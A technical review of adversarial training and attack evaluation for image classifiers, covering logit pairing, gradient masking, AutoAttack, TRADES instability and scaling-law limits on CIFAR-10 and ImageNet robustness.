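A network's logits are the raw scores that it computes for the labels before it converts them into probabilities. In ordinary adversarial training, the network learns to give an image and its attacked copy the same label, but nothing tells it that the two pictures are almost identical. Kannan and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the two sets of logits move apart:

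J + λ · (1/m) Σᵢ D( f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ) )

J is the usual loss on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and m is the number of image pairs in the batch. The function f returns the logits, x̃ᵢ is the attacked copy of image xᵢ, D measures the difference between the two sets of logits, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet with this penalty and 3.9% without it, at a budget of 16/255. Earlier defences had reached at most 1.5%. These figures are the lowest from a set of targeted attacks, each with at most 10 steps and a step size of at most 2/255. From a random start, such an attack can move a pixel across at most 63% of its allowed range.

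Engstrom and colleagues tested the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. The released evaluation code ran 20 attack steps by default, and raising this to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. The targeted attack produced the chosen wrong label on 98.6% of the images and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

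However, the 27.9% and 0.6% accuracies come from different networks. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the 0.6% result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released. Mosbach and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using the same weights throughout, on a second released model, which Kannan and colleagues had adapted to Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy was 31.8% under 10 targeted steps, 10.0% under 400 larger steps, and 3.6% when they added 100 restarts.

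Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images to see why short attacks had failed. Each plot varied the image along the sign of the gradient in one direction and at random in another. Around some images, the logit-pairing network's loss was lower and bumpier than that of a normally trained network. PGD needed more steps to increase this loss, but it succeeded about as often as it did against the normal network. At a budget of 16/255, both networks' accuracy was roughly zero.

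They also pointed out that the training method departs from the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues in two ways. Part of the loss comes from clean images, and the inner attack pushes each image towards one particular wrong label instead of maximizing the loss on the true one. The network therefore never trains against the min-max problem's worst case.

Mosbach and colleagues also examined two methods from the same paper that need less computation. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two unrelated clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Neither requires attacked images during training. The results below are for MNIST, with untargeted attacks and a budget of 0.3.

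| Training method | 40 small steps | 200 large steps | 200 large steps, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The large steps were about twenty times the size of the small ones. Attacking with more steps of a better size removed nearly half of the apparent robustness of the two low-compute methods, and restarts removed most of the rest.

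For individual images, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of all 10,000 attack runs on a network trained with clean logit pairing. They marked a loss of −ln(0.1), about 2.30, above which the network must be wrong, because the true label then has a probability below 0.1 and the other nine labels share more than 0.9, so at least one of them is more likely. For some images, only a small share of the starting points led to a loss that high. Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, found that the final losses on their own networks were tightly clustered, so nearly any starting point was good enough.

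Adversarial logit pairing did better than the two related methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, a network trained with the pairing penalty but only clean images in the ordinary loss kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 6.7% for adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, adding the penalty to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gains were real or came from a distorted loss surface that even their longest attack had not overcome.

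### Why the curve flattens after multi-step training

Qin and colleagues measured how far the loss surface around an image departs from a straight slope. Their measure is the largest error that a linear prediction makes anywhere in the box:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ in the box of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − ⟨δ, ∇L(x)⟩ |

If γ is zero, the gradient at the original image predicts the loss everywhere in the box, and one FGSM step finds the maximum. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 PGD steps in the inner attack, using a budget of 8/255. γ was around 10 with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. A network that assigns equal probability to all ten labels has a loss of 2.30, so an error of 10 makes the linear prediction useless, while an error of 0.1 hardly matters.

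On a nearly linear loss surface, the gradient's sign stays the same for most pixel values throughout the attack. With a step size of ε/4, an attack that starts at the original image reaches a corner of the box of allowed perturbations after four steps, and later steps can only adjust the few pixel values whose gradient changes sign. This fits Doldo and colleagues' finding that successful attacks with that step size took a median of two or three steps, which is too few to move any pixel value by the full budget of ε.

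A loss curve that flattens early does not mean the network is robust. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on greyscale pictures of clothing, using 20-step attacks with two budgets. He then recorded every step of a 20-step test attack on 3,000 images per network. The loss levelled off before the last step at both budgets. The adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves even though their robust accuracies differed substantially. They differed more clearly in the step at which each image was first misclassified. The experiment is small, but the result makes sense, because the loss can flatten whether the attack has succeeded or failed.

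### How single-step training collapses

Training with a single FGSM step takes much less compute than training with PGD, but FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full budget, so it tests each image at only one corner of the box of allowed perturbations. The network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by distorting the loss surface so that the gradient at the original image points to a harmless corner.

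Suppose the loss along one line is 0.2 at the original image, 3.0 after a move of four levels and 0.3 after a move of eight. With a budget of eight levels, FGSM moves all eight in one step, to where the loss is 0.3, and the image counts as safe. PGD with steps of two levels passes through the point at four levels, where the loss is 3.0 and the network misclassifies the image.

This failure can appear abruptly during training. A network that had been gaining robustness loses nearly all its accuracy under PGD, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. A plausible explanation for the speed is that the bending reinforces itself. Once the loss surface begins to bend, FGSM produces weaker attacks, the training loss falls, and the weight updates tend to bend the surface further.

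Mądry and colleagues saw single-step training fail at large perturbation budgets. They noted that at smaller budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same adversarial images as PGD, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train on.

Qin and colleagues proposed to prevent the bending by adding γ to the training loss, together with a penalty on the size of the gradient term. Finding γ requires a shorter inner search than ordinary adversarial training does, and their ImageNet network trained five times as fast. On CIFAR-10, their network scored 54.2% under a weak 20-step attack and 51.1% under their strongest attack. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture scored higher under the weak attack (56.8%) but lower under the strongest one (48.8%). The two attacks differed in their loss function and choice of targets as well as in their search, so extra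 steps alone might not have reversed the order.

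## Why can a converged attack still overstate robustness?

An attack can appear to have converged because its gradient has become useless, a problem called gradient masking that occurs even in ordinary deterministic classifiers. The loss may saturate, so its gradient rounds to zero or picks up large rounding errors. The loss surface may be flat or jagged around the image. The attack may also follow an accurate gradient towards a wrong label that it can't reach, while another wrong label is within reach. Extra steps rarely help with any of these problems.

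### A saturated loss

Let zᵢ be the logit for label i, pᵢ the probability that the network gives that label, and y the true label. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

∇L = (pᵧ − 1) ∇zᵧ + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, where the sum runs over the wrong labels

The first term pushes the true label's logit down, and the sum pushes the wrong labels' logits up. Both terms shrink as the network becomes more confident, because pᵧ approaches 1 and the other probabilities approach 0. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so a tiny gradient is as useful as a large one until the computer rounds it to zero.

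Suppose there are two labels and the true label's logit is 17 higher than the other's. Its probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁷), and e⁻¹⁷ is about 0.00000004. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so the computer rounds the denominator to 1. The true label's probability becomes exactly 1, the first term becomes exactly zero, and the attack no longer pushes the true label's logit down.

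The wrong label's term stays nonzero at larger leads. When the lead reaches about 87 logits, the wrong label's probability falls below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest number that the 32-bit format stores at full precision. Beyond that point the computer may return zero, which leaves no gradient, so PGD stops changing the image.

Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. The network's gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. APGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while APGD with a different loss lowered it to 41.2%. Ordinary PGD also found many more adversarial examples when Croce and Hein divided all the logits by 10, 100 or 1,000. Dividing by a positive constant doesn't change which logit is highest, so the network's predictions and true robustness stayed the same.

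### Zero gradients in ballot classifiers

Saturation can also occur in undefended networks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied such networks, which decide whether a voter has filled in the bubble next to a candidate's name. They ran a 20-step PGD attack on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles. On a 20-layer network trained on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles, the gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 images.

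To find the cause, they worked through the arithmetic for two similar-looking marks on a second 20-layer network. The first mark's logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a lead of 97.8. The wrong label's probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but it was computed as zero, and so was the gradient. The second mark's lead was 36.6, so the wrong label's probability was about 10⁻¹⁶, which was large enough to give a non-zero gradient.

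The cross-entropy attack gave impossible robust accuracies. The first network was 100% accurate under APGD even when the attacker could set every pixel to any value, and so could replace a filled bubble with a blank one. When Mahmood and colleagues switched to a loss based on the difference between the two logits, accuracy at this budget fell to 0%. Accuracy at 8/255 remained 100%, so the zero gradients had not hidden any weakness that the second loss could find at that budget.

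On another 20-layer network, trained on a set that included ambiguous marks, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because the attacker can always use less than the full budget. Attacking with the logit-difference loss instead reduced accuracy to 0% at 4/255.

### Rounding errors in a gradient that is not zero

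Rounding error can make a gradient point the wrong way before the gradient vanishes. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, compare the largest possible rounding error with the part of the gradient that closes the gap between the two highest logits, which is the part an untargeted attack needs most. As the gap grows in the true label's favor, this part shrinks and the relative error rises.

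Their remedy is to rescale the logits at every step, before computing cross-entropy:

L = CE( T · z / Δ, y )

Δ is the current gap between the two highest logits. The program treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. After rescaling, the gap is always T. An earlier version of the method set T to 1 because that worked well in experiments, whereas the 2025 paper derives the value that minimises the bound on relative error.

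For two labels, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to T/(1 + eᵀ), which is largest at T ≈ 1.28. T = 1 gives 97% of that maximum, so the exact value of T hardly matters in this case. With ten labels and nine equal runners-up, the best T is about 2.1, and T = 1 gives about 70% of the maximum. Rescaling at all matters far more than the choice of T. If the lead is 30 logits, rescaling with T = 1 makes the useful part roughly a hundred billion times larger.

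Yu and colleagues report that the new loss gives stronger attacks than the older losses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, their bound assumes a rounding error of fixed size. That assumption suits the subtraction of 1 from a probability close to 1, but small floating-point numbers otherwise keep their relative precision, so the bound is probably too pessimistic for other parts of the calculation.

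### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein avoid the exponentials in cross-entropy altogether. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR = −( zᵧ − max zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

The maximum is over the wrong labels, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest of all the logits. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and is positive only when the network misclassifies the image.

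Multiplying every logit by a positive number a and then adding b leaves the loss unchanged, because b cancels in both differences and a cancels between numerator and denominator. For example, logits of 30, 10 and 5, with the true label first, give a loss of −20/25 = −0.8. Dividing them by ten gives 3, 1 and 0.5, and the loss is still −2/2.5 = −0.8. Cross-entropy differs greatly between the two cases, because in 32-bit arithmetic the true label's probability is exactly 1 in the first and about 0.82 in the second.

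The numerator of DLR is an older loss by Carlini and Wagner, which also avoids exponentials but changes when the logits are rescaled. Across the networks that Croce and Hein tested, the older loss left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did on the same network, and never more than 5 points lower. DLR needs at least three labels, so Mahmood and colleagues used only the numerator for their ballots.

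### Flat and jagged loss surfaces

A better loss function can't help much if the network's outputs change erratically with the image. Xiao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 defence around a rule called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, which makes the output jump. The gradient describes the slope between jumps but gives no information about the jumps themselves.

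Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's tests, APGD lowered it to 40.0% with cross-entropy and 32.3% with a targeted form of DLR. An attack that uses no gradients lowered accuracy to 20.4%, and a longer run of the same attack lowered it to 8.0% on 500 images.

A flat loss surface causes a different problem. If the loss barely changes near the original image but rises steeply farther away, the gradient at the start may not indicate where the loss rises. The attack can then stall, with a loss curve that looks like normal convergence.

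A converged attack's loss curve reveals little about a network's robustness. In an August 2026 study, Durgule found similar loss curves for networks of very different robustness. The agreement between gradients at successive attack steps was also similar across these networks. The study has a single author and tested only one small network design. It also compared only normally and adversarially trained networks, so it doesn't test whether the curves could help detect a network that masks its gradients.

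### An attack on the wrong label or layer

An untargeted DLR attack raises whichever wrong label currently has the highest logit. Suppose the true label has a logit of 5 that the attacker can't lower, and two wrong labels have logits of 4 and 3. The budget allows the attacker to raise the first of these to at most 4.5, but the second to 6. The attack raises the first and stalls at 4.5, although raising the second would have caused a misclassification.

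Targeted attacks avoid this by optimizing toward each wrong label in turn. The targeted DLR loss replaces the numerator with the difference between the logits of the true label and the target. Its denominator is the highest logit minus the average of the third- and fourth-highest. If it subtracted only the third-highest logit, targeting the third-highest label would make the numerator and denominator equal, and the loss would be stuck at −1.

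Croce and Hein compared five restarts of an untargeted attack with one run of a targeted attack against each of nine target classes. The targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The difference was 1.8 points on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and 12.5 points on a network by Kim and Wang.

Even with the right label, if one logit in a difference-based loss has a much larger gradient than the other, the attack mostly follows that logit and neglects the other. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review combined with a testing toolkit, cites an attack that corrects for this imbalance and did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

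The attacker can also ignore the final output and attack a hidden layer. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu trained a separate classifier on a hidden layer's features and ran 100 PGD steps to raise that classifier's loss. They tested this on seven defences that had reported high robustness to PGD. Many images that fooled the added classifier also fooled the full network, and accuracy fell well below its level under PGD on the final output. They attribute the difference to the loss surface, which can be flat at the output while the hidden features still change sharply with the image.

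Part of the effect may instead come from using cross-entropy at the output. Croce and Hein had already tested five of the seven defences. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to targeted DLR lowered robust accuracy by more than 20 points on four of those five, even though neither loss uses hidden layers.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack combines attacks that fail for different reasons. The first, APGD with untargeted cross-entropy, works on ordinary networks and also helps against randomised ones. It keeps lowering the true label's probability after the first mistake, so a random draw is less likely to undo the error. The second, APGD with targeted DLR, handles saturated losses and targets wrong labels that an untargeted attack misses.

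The third is the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. It uses the gradients of the logits to approximate the boundary between the true label and a target label, then moves towards that boundary. The attack succeeds if the change it finds fits within the budget. FAB doesn't use a cross-entropy loss, which can saturate, but it still depends on useful gradients.

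The last attack, Square Attack, uses only the network's output scores. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the scores closer to a mistake. Because it doesn't use gradients, it can find adversarial examples where gradients are misleading. AutoAttack gives it 5,000 queries per image and runs the other attacks for 100 steps per run, with nine target labels for DLR and FAB.

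The table gives robust accuracies from Croce and Hein's tests, along with the figures they list as originally reported.

| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
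| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the three gradient attacks agreed closely and beat Square Attack by more than eight points, as expected when gradients are informative, since a random search uses less information. On their MNIST network, however, Square Attack did about two points better than the best gradient attack. Mosbach and colleagues needed up to two million gradient steps per image to lower a similar network's accuracy to 88.0%.

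The cross-entropy attack failed on the network by Pang and colleagues, leaving 89.5% accuracy where two other attacks left none. FAB failed on k-winners-take-all, where it found no adversarial examples. Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks. On every network, it left accuracy within 12 percentage points of the best attack's result.

The whole suite reduced the reported accuracy by more than 30 points on 8 of the 49 deterministic networks, and by more than 10 points for 7 of the 9 results on randomised defences. It failed to beat the original test on only one deterministic network, where it came within 0.03 points. Qin and colleagues had tested that network with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than the suite.

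Even AutoAttack can miss many adversarial examples. It reduced the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy to 18.5%, while the longer Square Attack reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of images.

### Feature scattering

In feature scattering, Zhang and Wang's variant of adversarial training, the inner attack perturbs the training images to make their features differ as much as possible from those of the clean images, rather than to raise the classification loss. Zhang and Wang reported 60.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, but AutoAttack reduced it to 36.6%.

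Croce and Hein's results for individual attacks explain the 24-point drop. APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 64.4%, higher than the original claim. Untargeted DLR with five restarts lowered it to 49.0%, and targeted DLR to 37.3%. So changing the loss accounts for about 15 points, and switching to a targeted attack for another 12. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, lowered accuracy to 59.1%, further than the 100-step gradient attack on cross-entropy did.

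The re-evaluation also reversed the ranking of two defences. By the reported figures, feature scattering was nearly 14 points more robust than the network of Mądry and colleagues, but under AutoAttack it was more than seven points less robust. It still retained substantial robustness, unlike the network of Pang and colleagues, and its clean accuracy of 90.0% was about three points higher than that of the Mądry network.

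### TRADES

Gradient masking can also arise by chance in a widely used training method. TRADES trains a network to classify clean images correctly and to give similar outputs for each image and its attacked copy:

min over θ of E[ CE( f(x), y ) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) ) ]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of label probabilities differ, and β is its weight. The inner attack maximises this difference, whereas the attack in standard adversarial training maximises the loss on the true label. Adversarial logit pairing uses a similar idea.

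Talluri lists the safety of TRADES among five points on which published work conflicts. The evidence against it comes from *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, which reports results for 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-100 with the same settings but different random seeds. One ordinary run scored 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another scored 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. A developer who picked the network with the higher PGD score would get about half the accuracy under AutoAttack.

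Part of that gap came from the short PGD attack, since 100 steps of APGD with cross-entropy lowered the second network's accuracy to 19.2%. But Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 12.2%, which suggests that misleading gradients also contributed. Plots of the network's loss around its input images showed a jagged surface.

The researchers counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. The table shows how many of ten runs were unstable on CIFAR-100 at a learning rate of 0.1. The batch size is the number of images in each weight update.

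| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem for β = 3 at a batch size of 128, but not for β = 1. The problem was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where only one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none at higher values. Croce and Hein also found no large overstatement for the original TRADES network on CIFAR-10, as AutoAttack lowered the network's reported accuracy from 56.4% to 53.1%. These results are a reason to check each TRADES run, but they don't discredit the method.

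In one unstable run, the network at times classified training images perturbed by the inner attack more accurately than clean ones. Gradients from the KL term spiked in the same period, while those from the clean-image term stayed steady. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to defeat this attack by distorting the loss surface. Some runs recovered on their own after an unusually large weight update.

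To trigger such a recovery, the researchers monitored the convergence measure FOSC during training. Whenever it exceeded a threshold, they added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. With the seeds that had produced unstable networks, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in ordinary runs. Average accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5%, so the more robust networks scored lower under PGD.

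## How far can adversarial training go?

In April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. It came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The top CIFAR-100 network was at 42.67%. Both are WideResNets, convolutional networks with unusually many channels in each layer. A WideResNet-94-16 has 94 layers, each 16 times the standard width.

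For ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported 71.0% in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 11.4 points above the previous record. Their network is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other. They tested the network on 5,000 of the validation images, following RobustBench's procedure.

| Dataset | Budget | Network | Weights | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
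|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million generated | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Vision transformer (ViT-g/14) | 1 billion | about 1.3 billion from the web | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The 365 million figure is an estimate based on the sizes of the 70-layer and 82-layer networks of the same width. The ImageNet accuracy is not comparable with the other two because the budget is half as large and the training set is far bigger.

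Two CIFAR-10 results look better than the record. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy for a vision transformer. They measured the robust accuracy themselves, and the leaderboard did not list the network in April 2026.

The other is MeanSparse, an operator added to an adversarially trained network to suppress small variations in its features. It raised the record network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%. But an attack that replaces the operator's gradient with that of a simpler function lowered accuracy to 73.10%, slightly less than the network had without the operator. The same happened with another CIFAR-10 network (68.94%, against 71.07% without the operator) and with the CIFAR-100 leader (42.25%, against 42.67%).

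### How the CIFAR-10 record rose

The network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the leaderboard. TRADES reached 53.08% in 2019, and Carmon and colleagues reached 59.53% the same year by adding unlabelled images from outside CIFAR-10. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues combined extra images with a much larger network and reached 65.88%.

The next large gain came from diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* used 50 million generated images to reach 70.69% in 2023. A modified WideResNet raised this to 71.07% later that year, and Bartoldson and colleagues added another 2.6 points in 2024.

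### What produced the gains

Extra data had the clearest effect. Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra images. On CIFAR-10, the extra images raised robust accuracy from 57.20% to 65.88% and clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 30.03% to 36.88%.

Generated images can do as much, even though the diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 photographs. RobustBench therefore does not count them as extra data. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while training a vision transformer, and measured accuracy under 40-step PGD:

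| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The first 20% brought more than half of the gain in robustness, and the last 10% brought none. The size of the effect is partly due to architecture, since vision transformers need more data than convolutional networks.

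Larger networks are also more robust, but the benefit shrinks with size and seems to depend on the amount of data. With 100 million generated images, a later method by Gowal and colleagues reached 58.63% on an 18-layer network, 63.44% on a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.11% on a WideResNet-70-16. With one million generated images, another method gained 0.4 points when the network grew from 70 to 106 layers. A third method, which used only CIFAR-10's own images, gained 1.35 points from replacing a WideResNet-34-10 with a WideResNet-70-16.

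Longer training also helps. When Wu and colleagues trained their larger transformer for five times as many epochs, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 72.17% to 74.97%, a gain more than three times as large as the one from moving to the larger transformer.

Two smaller changes concern the training itself. The first is a smooth activation function, the function that each unit applies to its input. The common choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The slope of a smooth alternative such as SiLU, which multiplies the input x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), has no jump. This matters because both the attack and the weight update follow gradients, and a gradient is a better guide to nearby points when it changes gradually. Bartoldson and colleagues used SiLU in all their networks, but it is hard to tell from the leaderboard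 how much it contributes. A WideResNet-28-10 with an adjustable version of SiLU reached 61.55% with about six million generated images, while other methods reached 60.75% and 61.04% on the same architecture with one million, a difference small enough that the extra data could explain it.

The second is weight averaging. The program keeps a second copy of the weights and moves it slightly towards the current weights after each update:

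w̄ ← 0.995 w̄ + 0.005 w

Bartoldson and colleagues used this setting. The average w̄ mostly reflects the last few hundred updates, which smooths out their individual fluctuations, and the developer tests w̄ instead of w. On one 34-layer network, averaging raised robust accuracy from 61.56% to 62.54% and clean accuracy by 0.7 points. Averaging adds almost no computation, but it gives a one-time gain that a developer cannot scale up.

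To adversarially train a network with a billion weights on ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues had to reduce the computation required. They trained mostly on shrunken images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step PGD. In a trial on a smaller transformer, shrinking the images to a quarter of their area cut the computation by 75% and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the final full-size stage, accuracy was 39.3%. One-step attacks in the first stage worked as well as three-step ones and did not cause the collapse that single-step training can.

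Most of the web images had captions instead of labels. The researchers used a fixed text network to turn each caption into a list of numbers, and trained the image network to produce a matching list even when the image was attacked. Because they enlarged both the network and the dataset, the 71.0% does not show how much each contributed.

### Robust overfitting

More data matters so much partly because adversarial training overfits badly. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on test images rises for part of the training and then falls, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. By contrast, an ordinary network can usually keep fitting its training images for a long time without much harm to its test accuracy.

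Adversarial training lowers the training loss by shaping the network's decision boundary around the boxes of 50,000 training images. After a certain point, further changes suit only those boxes and make predictions less stable in the boxes around new images.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. The developer sets some images aside, attacks them after each epoch and keeps the weights that classify them most accurately. Rice and colleagues argued that this matched most of the improvements that other researchers had claimed for new training methods. Their leaderboard entry has a robust accuracy of 53.42%, compared with 53.08% for TRADES, although their network was twice as wide.

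Early stopping keeps a network from getting worse, but it also ends training before the network has learned all it could. Generated images address the cause, which is repeated training on the same images. Training on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs uses each photograph 1,000 times. With 50 million generated images, the same amount of training uses each image about once. The 2023 record still relied on early stopping, with 1,024 training images held back for the purpose. Wu and colleagues dropped early stopping and tested the final weights.

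### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more of everything would eventually solve CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, almost always using each image only once. They then fitted a formula to the loss on the test images:

L(N, D) = A/Nᵅ + B′/Dᵝ + E′

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, α and β are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. L is the TRADES loss, which combines errors on clean images with the effect of an attack.

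The other two quantities depend on how realistic the generated images are:

B′ = B (1 + FID)ˢ and E′ = E (1 + FID)ʳ

The exponents s and r are also fitted. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real images, and is zero when they match. The remaining loss E′ is 0.56 at an FID of 1.76, which is close to that of the best generator the researchers used, and 0.48 at an FID of zero.

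They fitted the main constants to 40 training runs on images from one generator, and the two exponents to runs on three more datasets. The formula then predicted the loss on two datasets they had left out of the fit. The formula worked poorly when they included the least realistic images, so they also tried a more complicated one, which gave a remaining loss of 0.52 at zero FID.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size (N) and number of training images (D). Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with about 6 × N × D for a language model, because a convolutional network reuses each weight at many places in the image and each training image needs a ten-step attack. At the best split, enlarging the network by 1% lowers the loss by as much as enlarging the dataset by 1%. The optimal N then grows as computation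 to the power 0.48, and the optimal D as computation to the power 0.52. With 100 times the computation, the optimal network is about 9 times as large and the optimal dataset has about 11 times as many images.

By this standard, the 2023 record network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights on more images. The smaller network reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the 2023 network. Bartoldson and colleagues' own record network used more computation.

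Even with further scaling and perfectly realistic images, robust accuracy is forecast to level off near 90%. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available in 2024. The record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so this estimate extrapolates across roughly nine orders of magnitude, and a small error in an exponent would change it enormously.

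The plateau also comes from one setup, WideResNets trained with TRADES on ten-step attacks. Wu and colleagues' transformer already does better than the record WideResNet, if their measurement holds up. Other architectures or training methods could plateau at a different level, and Bartoldson and colleagues themselves call for more efficient ones.

AI systems have not yet proved reliable at finding such methods. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 140 machine-learning research tasks, whose topics included robust training. Across all the tasks, the agents were far from reliably beating human-designed methods, and were better at tuning existing methods than inventing new ones.

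### Attacked images that mislead people

To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their record network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images, and the three people then labelled the originals. On average, the people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions.

The people correctly labelled an average of about 64% of the attacked images that the network misclassified, and GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. If the people had also been right about the other 7,371 images, which the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the plateau in the scaling law.

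The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class. The other 61% showed no clear object.

A budget of 8/255 is apparently large enough to change the true label of about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images. A classifier that matched human perception would count as wrong on those images, so 100% is not a sensible target for this benchmark. Without these invalid images, the record network's accuracy would be 79.49%, and the human average 96.46%.

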